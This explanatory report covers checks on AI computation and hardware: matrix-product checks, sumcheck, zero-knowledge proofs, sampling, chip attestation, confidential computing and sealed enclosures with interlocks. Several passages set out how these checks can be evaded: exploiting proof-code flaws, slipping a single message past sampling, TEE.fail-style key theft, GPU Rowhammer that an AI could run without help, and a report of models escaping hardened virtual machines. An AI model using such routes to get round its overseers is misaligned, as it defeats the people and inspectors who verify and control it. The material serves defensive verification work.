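The equations use numbers that wrap around, like the 11-number clock used for secret sharing, but with about two billion numbers. Wrapping could let a cheat substitute one number for another, such as 12 for 1, which are the same on an 11-number clock. Solberg therefore proves a bound for every intermediate value, so that none can grow large enough to wrap.

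### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without repeating the multiplication. To check a claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, the checker picks a random column of numbers *v*, computes *A* × (*B* × *v*), and compares the result with *C* × *v*.

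If *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a cheat changes the 50 to 51 and the checker picks the random vector *v* = (2, 3). Multiplying *B* by *v* gives (28, 38), and multiplying *A* by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the false product by *v* gives (104, 239), so the checker catches the cheat. The checker would have missed the error only if the second number in *v* had been 0.

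For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the full product takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications and the check takes 3*n*<sup>2</sup>. When *n* is 8,192, the check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications. If the random numbers are drawn from two billion possible values, a false product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. This limit holds whatever method of cheating is used, as long as the cheater has to state *C* before learning *v*.

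### The sumcheck idea

Freivalds' check requires the checker to have all three matrices, but this regulator isn't allowed to see the weights. Sumcheck, a method from the early 1990s, lets her check the sum of a huge number of terms, such as an entry of a matrix product, while looking up only one value at the end.

Suppose the owner has committed to four numbers in two rows, 3 and 5 above 2 and 7. They add up to 17, but he claims 18.

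- He has to describe the two row totals by a straight line, with the first total at position 0 and the second at position 1. The true line is 8 + *X*, which gives 8 and 9. To reach 18 he has to send a false one, such as 8 + 2*X*.
- The regulator picks a random position, say *X* = 4. The false line gives 16 there and the true one gives 12.
- Each column also follows a straight line. From 3 to 2, the first column reaches −1 at position 4, and from 5 to 7, the second reaches 13. The owner now has two numbers instead of four, and has to defend the claim that they add up to 16 instead of 12.
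- He has to lie again, this time by sending −1 + 18*X* instead of the true −1 + 14*X*. At a random position 2, the false line gives 35 and the true one gives 27.
- The regulator asks him to open the commitment at that point. The opened value is 27, which exposes the lie.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false claim survives a round only if the random position is where they cross. Each round halves the table, so a billion terms take only 30 rounds. Products of numbers give curves instead of lines, but these also cross in only a few places. An ordinary Merkle tree can open only the four original numbers, so Solberg's system first encodes the data with an error-correcting code that allows proofs about the positions in between.

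### Removing the questioner and hiding the weights

In practice the owner doesn't need to exchange messages with a regulator. He calculates each "random" number by hashing everything he has written in the proof so far, so he cannot know the number before writing that part and can change it only by changing what he wrote. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

A cheat can use this to try repeatedly in private. Solberg calculates that each attempt, one calculation of the hash function, succeeds with a probability of at most about 2<sup>−103</sup>. At 1,000 operations per attempt, the 70,000 accelerators would need about 11 million years to succeed. The calculation assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one, but doesn't rely on factoring, elliptic curves or lattices. The older system zkLLM (2024) uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break.

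Avoiding elliptic curves makes proofs larger. For one block of a language model, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a proof of about 0.9 megabytes with elliptic curves and 6.6 megabytes with hashes. The hash-based proof was faster to produce and check, partly because it used smaller numbers.

A proof system's code can have flaws even if the mathematics is right. Xia and colleagues found that in the revised public version of zkLLM, the proof was not tied to the values of the weights, so someone could alter the weights and still pass verification. An AI trying to cheat would probably look for flaws in the code before attacking the hash function.

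A zero-knowledge proof also mixes random numbers into the data so that the opened values reveal nothing about the weights. Solberg's system doesn't do this yet. He calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could recover every weight, and he recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

### What proofs cost now

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token, partly because it runs on a newer graphics processor. FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, handles a much larger model and hides the weights. According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks only one new token by default.

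Proofs of training cover much less. VeriLoRA proves one step of a type of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model performs as well as claimed on data that an auditor picks, but it doesn't prove the training steps. Its reported times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial data, not measurements of a complete run.

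| System and task | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Accelerator memory | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, a text of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 93 s | 37 GiB | 19 s |
| Sable, a text of 16,384 tokens | 32 billion | 398 s | 72 GiB | 40 s |
| FlashProve, 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | 223 s | 80 GB card | No figure |
| VeriLoRA, one fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 s | 56 GB | 47 s |
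| zkLLMPoT, an audit on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | 40 GB card | Under 0.5 s |

Xia and colleagues measured the figures for VeriLoRA and found that memory limits what a card can prove before speed does. The 13-billion-weight step doesn't fit on a 40 GB card. Sable also needs 101 to 175 GiB of ordinary memory, and FlashProve needs about 260 GB.

If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, Sable would need about 47 minutes on one card to prove a 4,096-token text from a model with a trillion weights. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At 50 times, a data centre that proved every answer could serve about 275,000 tokens per second instead of 14 million. It would be more realistic to prove one answer in a thousand, which would add only about 5% to the computing.

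Full proofs of large training runs would take too long to be practical. Xia and colleagues measured that proving a fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model took 11,100 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving the 41-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take the whole data centre about 1,250 years.

### Checking a random sample

Rerunning some of the work takes much less computation. If a fraction *f* of the pieces is false and a checker reruns *n* random pieces, the chance of finding at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1% false and 300 samples, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95%. This chance hardly depends on the total number of pieces. For a training run of a million equal steps, 300 samples are 0.03% of the work.

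The owner has to commit to all the results, for instance with a Merkle tree, before learning which ones the checker wants to see. If he knew the sample in advance, he could compute only those results honestly.

Sampling works against cheating in bulk, but it would almost never catch an AI that needs to smuggle out only one short message. If a verifier checks 300 answers out of a million, a single false answer has only a 0.03% chance of being among them.

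The checker also needs the weights to repeat the work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest repeating it on small computer clusters that both sides have physically secured. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead produces a zero-knowledge proof for each sampled piece. Song is an independent researcher, and he measured the results himself.

Song's provider can draw the sample himself by hashing his commitments, but this is risky with few samples. Suppose a cheat has a 5% chance of passing with 300 samples. He can change an irrelevant detail in his commitments and draw again until he passes, which takes about 20 attempts on average. To keep the total chance of success below one in a trillion even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, a checker looking for 1% forgery would need about 7,200 samples. If an outsider supplies the random numbers after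 the commitment, the provider cannot retry in private, and far fewer samples are enough.

By default, Song uses 315 samples and guarantees only that less than half of the work was false. He chose this threshold because the common ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model, falsify nearly all of the work. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples. His prover took 450 seconds with 153 samples on a model with just 0.6 billion weights, so the method isn't yet faster than a full proof by Solberg's system.

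### Why honest runs disagree

Two honest runs of the same model often give slightly different numbers, because computers round after each step and don't always add numbers in the same order. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Accelerators split long sums differently depending on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

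The difference is usually negligible, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks. Every later word then depends on the changed one, so the two answers may have little in common even though nobody cheated.

One solution is to fix the order of every operation, which restricts the usable chips and software. Solberg instead uses whole numbers for the sums, because these give the same total in any order, but this changes the model slightly. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. It scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. An owner who wants to use these proofs has to serve the whole-number version to customers.

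Song keeps the original arithmetic and allows for rounding. His system checks each operation separately, starting from the recorded inputs, so that small errors don't accumulate. In his tests it accepted all of the roughly 3.8 million honest results. But he estimates that a dishonest provider could exploit the allowance by skipping parts of the calculation whose effect is smaller than the rounding, which would save 12% to 15% of the computing for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34% to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. This assumes the provider knows exactly which parts are safe to skip.

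### Disputes, fingerprints and training records

If two parties run the same calculation and disagree, a referee can settle the dispute by recomputing only the first step on which they differ. To find that step, both parties commit to their intermediate results, and the referee compares these at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where they diverged, and so on. A calculation with a trillion steps takes about 40 comparisons. At least one party must be honest, and the arithmetic must be exact, since rounding could otherwise cause the disagreement. The second party also needs the weights, which a company with a secret model won't allow.

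Activation fingerprints are short summaries of the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. A checker who has the model runs it on the same text and checks whether the summaries are close enough. This takes about as much computation as processing the text once and tolerates rounding differences, but it gives statistical evidence rather than a bound on what a cheat can do. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use a similar comparison to check outgoing answers and so slow the theft of weights.

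Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, checks a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between them. A checker repeats the training between a few pairs of consecutive copies and tests whether each result is close to the later copy.

Researchers have since forged records that pass this test even though the training they describe never happened. The forgeries exploited the test's tolerance for rounding errors and the developer's freedom to choose the data and settings. For example, someone who steals a finished model can invent a training history that approaches it in steps too small for the checker to distinguish from rounding errors. Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance, and committing to the data and settings before training removes much of the freedom. But Baker and colleagues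 still list detecting data and code designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that an answer came from the committed model, but the model may still be dangerous. If its trainer planted a backdoor, the proof confirms that the backdoored model ran correctly. The model may also do less than its size suggests. Xia and colleagues describe a 2026 attack in which the provider picks weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one, and the proof remains valid. A regulator who tested those weights knows how well they perform, but a customer paying for a large model may get the equivalent of a small one.

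The input may be false too. If an agent reads that a bank account holds $1 million, a proof can show that the model received this figure and acted on it, but not that the money exists. The checker also needs to see the complete input or at least a commitment to it, because hidden instructions at the beginning could change the answer.

What a proof guarantees depends on the exact wording of the statement it proves. A provider could cut a reply short to save computation, and Solberg says that FlashProve would accept the shortened reply as valid. Sable also proves that the model stopped according to its rules. When the model chooses words at random, the customer sends a fresh random number with the request. This number helps determine the seed, so the provider cannot simply choose a seed that gives the answer it prefers. The provider could still refuse requests until it receives a number that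 gives such an answer, but customers can count the refusals.

Even a complete proof doesn't show which chip did the work. Song writes that his proofs are about whether the provider has a correct record of the calculation, "not about which GPU executed what". The proofs also can't show that the owner's chips did nothing else, so an owner could prove that many answers came from the approved model while running a forbidden one elsewhere.

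### Accounting for all the computing

In a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors check that the reports are true and that the models follow the rules. For undeclared computing, they must establish that known data centres ran nothing beyond what was declared and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

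Checking a known data centre for secret training runs means comparing the computation its chips could have done with the computation its owner has proved. Together, the 70,000 accelerators perform 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second, or about 8.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> in a year. If the owner proves runs that add up to 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the remaining 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> would be enough for almost three secret training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The owner has to show that this remaining capacity was idle or explain how it was used.

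The account also has to be precise. Its total assumes the chips use 40% of their capacity. An owner who claimed the software achieved only 35% could hide 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year, enough for one secret training run. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best possible efficiency as an open research problem. Power meters provide a check on the total without relying on the owner's figures, and chips that sign reports of what they run could provide another.

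An owner can also declare work that took almost no computing. He could calculate an answer once and report it ten thousand times, or declare a huge model whose weights make it equivalent to a tiny one, and use the time saved for something else. Inspectors therefore have to estimate how much computing the declared results needed, which is harder than checking that the results are correct.

None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about, because its owner has made no claims to check. To find such sites, Baker and colleagues suggest using intelligence agencies, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, with satellite images as a supplement.

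## Getting a chip to report what it is running

In attestation, a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded. This takes far less computing than a mathematical proof, which also doesn't show which chip did the work. But attestation works only as long as the chip's owners can't get the secret key it signs with.

### From power-on to a signed report

Nvidia publishes few details of how its accelerators do this, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. On the H100 accelerator it runs roughly as follows, with a last step that the owner of a model can add:

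1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret identity key into the chip's fuses, and Nvidia certifies the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the secret one.
2. When the power comes on, the chip runs boot code that nobody can change. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the next program and measures the program, which means hashing it, before starting it. That program treats the next one in the same way.
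3. The chip mixes its built-in secret with the measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the chip cannot hand in an old report.
5. The chip returns a report of 64 records, with hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs it with the attestation key.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes.
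7. Only if everything matches does the model's owner send the key that decrypts the weights.

Altered firmware gets a different attestation key in the third step, so it cannot sign a report in the name of the original.

A dishonest operator could pass the challenge to an honest machine, return that machine's genuine report and collect the decryption key himself. To prevent this, the protected program creates a new key pair and includes a hash of the public key in the signed report. The model's owner encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only the program that created the pair can read it.

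Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this kind of binding on a security chip emulated in software. The verifier accepted a correct report and detected a change to the measurement that stood for the model. It rejected an old report and a false record of an agent's action attached to a genuine report. The test shows that the steps work together, but because the chip was emulated, it doesn't show that a real chip protects its key.

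### Refusing code and reporting code

The H100 uses both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot blocks any program that lacks a valid signature. Measured boot lets any program start but records its hash first, so the program cannot run without leaving a record.

The record usually sits in a register that programs can add to but not overwrite. Suppose the register holds two digits and starts at 0. To add a measurement, the chip multiplies the current value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. If the boot program, operating system and driver measure 12, 35 and 48, the register goes to 12, 19 and 81. If a tampered operating system measures 36 instead, the register goes to 12, 20 and 88. In this toy version, the tampered system could report a false 41 for the driver and bring the register back to 81. A real chip uses a hash function instead, and nobody knows a feasible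 way to find a measurement that would bring the register back to the expected value.

Secure boot works even if nobody checks what the machine is running, but it accepts any software with the right signature, including an old version with a known flaw. It also lets whoever holds the signing key decide what runs. Measured boot leaves that decision to whoever reads its report, and doesn't by itself stop any software from running. Withholding the decryption key from a machine with the wrong software keeps it from reading the model weights, though the machine still runs.

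An H100's report covers its firmware but not the model it runs, so it isn't enough for a regulator who has approved one particular model. The program that loads the model also has to measure the weights by hashing them, and the regulator has to approve that program. Sokolov notes that not all operators measure the weights today. Hashing the whole model takes about 17 minutes, so it is practical when a model starts but not for every request.

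### Confidential computing on accelerators

To protect a model, an H100 needs a processor with a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts the whole memory of a virtual machine with a key that the computer's operator never has. In Nvidia's confidential computing mode, the virtual machine and the H100 agree on keys and encrypt the data they exchange. The H100 also blocks the rest of the computer from using most of its controls.

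Gu and colleagues tested how well it closes them by reading all 4.2 million addresses in one of the H100's control areas. About 8% returned a value without the protection, and only 1,042 addresses did with it. Nvidia has not documented what most control registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ones still readable matter. They also found that some details of the commands travel unencrypted. An operator could use these details to follow what the program is doing, and perhaps to repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

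According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also leaves its own memory and its links to other accelerators unencrypted, while the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Encrypting the links matters for large models, which need many accelerators at once.

### The cost in speed

Early measurements were discouraging. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, ran several models on one H100, repeatedly swapping them in and out of its memory. Turning on confidential mode cut throughput by about 31% to 41%. Much of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting the models each time they were loaded.

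A service that keeps one model in memory avoids most of that. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs with and without the protection on the same computer with eight B200 accelerators.

| Task on B200 accelerators | Speed lost to confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One accelerator, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| One accelerator, adapted software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
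| Four accelerators, one large model | 1.5% |
| Eight accelerators, the same model | About 3%, or 14% with short answers |
| Eight accelerators, training | 10% to 13% |

The calculations run as fast as before, but the encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds to every command the processor sends. Software that sends 180 small commands for each step loses a lot of time, though bundling them into one command avoids almost all of the delay. Training slows down more because better software cannot remove the delay from encrypting traffic between accelerators.

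If these figures held for the whole 100 MW data centre, confidential mode would add four to six days to its 41-day training run. Mathematical proofs would add far more. But Asad and Grunseid tested a single computer and did not measure traffic between computers. They also assumed the system was secure, and they work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from low figures.

### What a valid report shows

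A valid report shows that a key certified by the manufacturer signed the hashes it contains in reply to the verifier's challenge. Any further conclusion depends on what the verifier knows about the hashed programs and the machine. A report can be valid even if a hashed program has a dangerous flaw or a hashed model has a backdoor.

The report also describes the software as it was when the chip measured it. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from hardened virtual machines by exploiting flaws in programs that were already running. Attestation would not have revealed this, because the right programs had been started. Requesting a new report every minute doesn't help unless the chip measures the running software again. Even then, a hash taken in memory can miss changes in data that a program is supposed to change.

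Between two reports, an owner could restart the accelerator, run a forbidden model overnight and load the approved one again before morning, and both reports would still be genuine. To rule this out, the chip needs a restart counter that can only go up and a protected record of what it loaded each time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists such counters among the components designers would need, along with secure meters of the work done. Inspectors would still have to deal with chips that never report at all.

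A report also doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. Timed signals can limit how far away the machine could be, but three attacks published in 2025 showed how much physical access matters.

### Attacks from beside the machine

All three attacks use a small device between a computer's memory and its processor, and they defeat the processor's protection rather than the accelerator's. Intel's SGX protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current types of server memory.

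| Attack | Products | Access | Equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | A device at a memory slot | About $50 | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A device at a memory slot | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | The same, and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys, and with them false assurances about Nvidia accelerators |

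Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used second-hand parts for TEE.fail, CyberInsider reports. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes. It requires control of the operating system, which the owner of a data centre already has. An AI that had taken over the operating system would need a helper only for the device.

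*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way server processors encrypt their memory. The same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. If a memory cell holds only "yes" or "no", someone who has once seen the encrypted form of each can recognise the answer from then on without breaking the cipher, so even a 256-bit key doesn't prevent this.

An older Intel product for personal computers changed the encryption with every write and resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Fixing the problem on servers requires a new encryption unit inside the processor, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for one as unrealistic.

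Losing the attestation key is worse than losing the contents of one machine, because an owner who has the key can sign reports for software that has no protection. Nvidia's system also relies on the processor's report that a protected virtual machine is controlling the accelerator. According to the team's website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), a stolen processor key therefore lets an attacker run AI programs without the protection the customer believes is there. The manufacturer can revoke the key once it learns of the theft, but it may never find out if the thief uses the key discreetly.

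SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix for TEE.fail. Both companies regard such physical attacks as outside the protection they promise. Gu and colleagues describe a similar limit for Nvidia's accelerators. The threat model covers an attacker who intercepts traffic between the processor and accelerator, or even removes the accelerator from the computer, but not one who opens the package to read the memory inside.

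This position makes sense for the market these products were built for. A hospital that rents computers from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest administrator, and the company can guard its building against people who would physically tamper with the machines. *TEE Anchor* and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) build on this by adding evidence of which organisation or data centre has the machine.

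It makes much less sense if the adversary is the chip's owner. An owner who promised a foreign government not to run unapproved programs could spend about $143,000 per chip to avoid detection, while the equipment costs less than $1,000 and can be reused on the next machine. If inspectors relied on today's processors and accelerators with no further protection, the claim of a 99% chance of detection would be false. They would also need sealed enclosures that keep the owner away from the memory.

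### Memory faults that need no hands

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, and heavy use of some cells can disturb their neighbours and flip bits that a program has no permission to change. This effect is called Rowhammer. An AI that can run programs on an accelerator could attempt it without a helper, unlike the physical attacks.

Researchers have known the effect in ordinary computers for more than a decade, but on accelerators it developed within about a year:

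- In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers at the University of Toronto flipped eight bits in an Nvidia A6000, an accelerator for workstations. Flips of this kind were enough to damage the accuracy of a model. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports.
- Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used such flips to give an ordinary program control of the entire computer. It could also read other users' secret keys and model weights. Error correction was off, as it was by default at two cloud companies they checked.
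- Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same type of accelerator, compared with 16 in the first attack. They took control of the computer with error correction on.

Error correction stores extra bits that can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. This was adequate while flips were rare, but with thousands of times more of them, some blocks contain two or three, and the correction fails. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

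Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, warned its members that a new driver alone does not fully solve the problem. It told them to check that error correction was on, along with the IOMMU, which limits the parts of the computer's main memory an accelerator can reach. Both protections make an attack harder, but the Toronto researchers have bypassed each of them.

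All the successful attacks were on a type of memory called GDDR6. Tom's Hardware reports that another group of researchers found most of 25 accelerators with this memory vulnerable, but none with the newer types they tried. The large accelerators in AI data centres use stacked memory called HBM, in which the Toronto group has found no flips. So there is no published attack of this kind on the 70,000 accelerators in the example. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same A6000 seemed to have a handful of weak bits in 2025 and was found to have a great many a year later. Lin, Yan and colleagues also point out that Nvidia's notice lists newer generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, as possibly affected.

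A designer should at least avoid running an AI on the same computer as the program that is meant to check it. Stronger error correction would help, though it would use some memory and reduce speed. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter on the A6000 becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Attestation won't catch the attack, because the bits flip after the measurement.

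### Whom one still has to trust

Nvidia designs the H100, signs its firmware, certifies its key, publishes the reference hashes and confirms whether a certificate is still valid. TSMC makes the chips. A government that could compel Nvidia, or a thief with its signing keys, could produce false reports that no verifier could tell from real ones. A dishonest factory could keep copies of the identity keys or add a hidden circuit.

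Sokolov compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder, which is credible because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator reads it, while the airline does neither. He concedes that this only shifts the need for trust to the manufacturer. That may be good enough for a regulator checking an American AI company, but it probably isn't for an agreement between the United States and China, because a Chinese inspector has no reason to regard an American manufacturer as neutral. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification that relies on the chip itself. One remedy would be to scan finished chips and compare their circuits with the published design, but they list this as an unsolved research problem.

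The comparison requires a published design. Two projects provide one for the root of trust, the small part that all the other checks depend on. OpenTitan, which Google started and the non-profit company lowRISC hosts, is a complete security chip design. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that manufacturers can build into a larger chip such as a processor or an accelerator. Anyone can inspect the circuits and boot code of either for flaws or back doors.

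OpenTitan and the second version of Caliptra can also check post-quantum signatures when they start. This matters because the key that verifies the first program may have to last as long as the chip, and the NSA wants operators to prioritize such keys. OpenTitan can require a hash-based signature in addition to an elliptic-curve one. Caliptra pairs its elliptic-curve signature with either ML-DSA or a hash-based signature, and the hash-based one is safer for such a long-lived key. The signatures on attestation reports need the same protection, because someone who can forge them doesn't need to attack the boot process.

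An accelerator can have an open root of trust while the rest of it is closed. The firmware that manages memory, encrypts traffic and blocks access to the controls is much larger than the root of trust, and on Nvidia's chips most of it is secret. Baker and colleagues still list thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection as work to be done, followed by building them into the leading AI chips.

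## Sealing the hardware and letting it refuse to run

The owner of a data centre can use a device costing less than $1,000 to make today's processors sign false reports. A true report can reveal a forbidden program but doesn't stop it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes a design to address both problems, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed case would keep the owner away from the electronics, and a small processor inside would check what the accelerator does and block it if it breaks a rule. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

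### The case, the processor and the interlock

The case, or secure enclosure, surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the checking processor. It can be as small as a chip or as large as a rack of servers. Large cases are easier to add to existing equipment but harder to maintain. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. At that rate, the 70,000 accelerators in the example would be interrupted about 38 times a day, and technicians could not open a sealed case each time. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare accelerators. The case also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving a gap that a probe could fit through.

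The checking processor, called the guarantee processor, applies the rules and signs the results. For example, it could certify that a model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, without revealing how the developer trained it. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, so it can recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its makers can publish the whole design.

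The interlock is a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the accelerator. The guarantee processor uses it to inspect, encrypt or stop this traffic. Even a malicious accelerator can send data only through the interlock, so nobody has to trust the accelerator's logic to control where its data go. The design aims to meet the three conditions Anderson set for a reference monitor in 1972: the case prevents tampering, the interlock covers every path, and the guarantee processor is small enough to analyse.

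Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for an interlock that other companies could add is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. But accelerators in the same rack also exchange data over faster direct links that bypass this card. An interlock on the card would therefore control the rack as a whole, and the case would have to enclose all of it.

### Following a limit on training

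Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Petrie and Aarne sketch how the interlocks could enforce this across thousands of accelerators:

1. Every accelerator restarts with an empty memory. Its interlock picks a new identity number and sets its counter to zero.
2. The interlock counts the operations its accelerator performs.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches a list of all the accelerators that contributed to the data, with a count for each.
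4. The receiving interlock adds the new entries to its own list. If an accelerator is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the counts on its list add up to 10<sup>26</sup>, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator.

The interlocks need a list because a single running total would count some work twice. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, the first would add the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for 70,000 accelerators takes up only about two megabytes.

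A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, exporting the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock hashes all incoming data, and an auditor has to confirm that the data either came from people or is at least, say, three months old. Small amounts may enter without an explanation, but the interlock adds them up. With a three-month wait, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting in total to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

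The count in step 2 is harder to secure than the flow of data. The interlock can read the accelerator's own counters, examine the programs sent to it or estimate the work from its power use, but a compromised accelerator could report false counts. The safest method is to assume that every accelerator runs at full speed whenever it is on. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, the 70,000 accelerators would use up the allowance in 16.5 days. Since they use only 40% of their capacity, an honest developer would lose more than half of the permitted training. Recomputing random samples would allow a fairer count.

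### Keeping chips in an approved group

A rule about which chips may work together relies less on counting. The owner declares which accelerators will exchange data, and each interlock looks up the public keys of its approved partners. Each interlock then creates a random key, sends it to those partners encrypted, and uses it to encrypt everything its accelerator sends, so a chip outside the group cannot read the data. The same method could protect the model's weights, because a thief who copied them from the network could not use them elsewhere.

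Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 encrypting with its ordinary circuits would need about 3% of its computing power to protect its direct links to other accelerators and 0.5% for traffic to the wider network. Dedicated circuits could encrypt the traffic with little delay. But each device holds its partners' keys, so someone who breaks into one can read what the partners send and may be able to forge their messages.

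Governments have shown interest in rules of this kind. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, relying on a Reuters report, describes an unfinished American export rule under which even orders of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence. The buyer could avoid needing one only if the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and prevented the buyer from linking them into a cluster.

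### How many cases inspectors have to check

A tamper-evident case works only if someone inspects it. The sampling formula used for checking computations also gives the number of accelerators, out of 70,000, that inspectors have to examine. The figures below assume that inspectors choose accelerators at random, never check the same one twice and always recognise tampering.

| Accelerators the owner has altered | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
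|---|---|---|
| 700 (1%) | About 300 | About 460 |
| 70 (0.1%) | About 2,900 | About 4,500 |
| 1 | 66,500 | 69,300 |

The owner in the example promised that if he ran unapproved programs on more than 700 accelerators, inspectors would have a 99% chance of finding out within a week. If he has to open the cases to run them, inspectors need only about 460 checks a week, or 66 a day. A broken seal stays broken, so they can find it even if the unapproved program ran for only a day. If inspectors recognise only half of the opened cases they check, they need about twice as many checks.

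Using one case per rack of 72 accelerators requires only about 970 seals. But an owner could then fit 700 altered accelerators into ten racks, and inspectors would have to check about 360 racks for a 99% chance of finding one of those ten. If the owner altered only 70 accelerators, they would all fit in one rack, and inspectors would have to check nearly every rack for the same chance of finding it.

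The inspectors must also choose for themselves which accelerators to inspect, and count any that the owner cannot produce. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company could report a few altered devices as lost. They expect such cheating to involve only a few trusted employees, since others might report it, but note that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's deception over diesel emissions.

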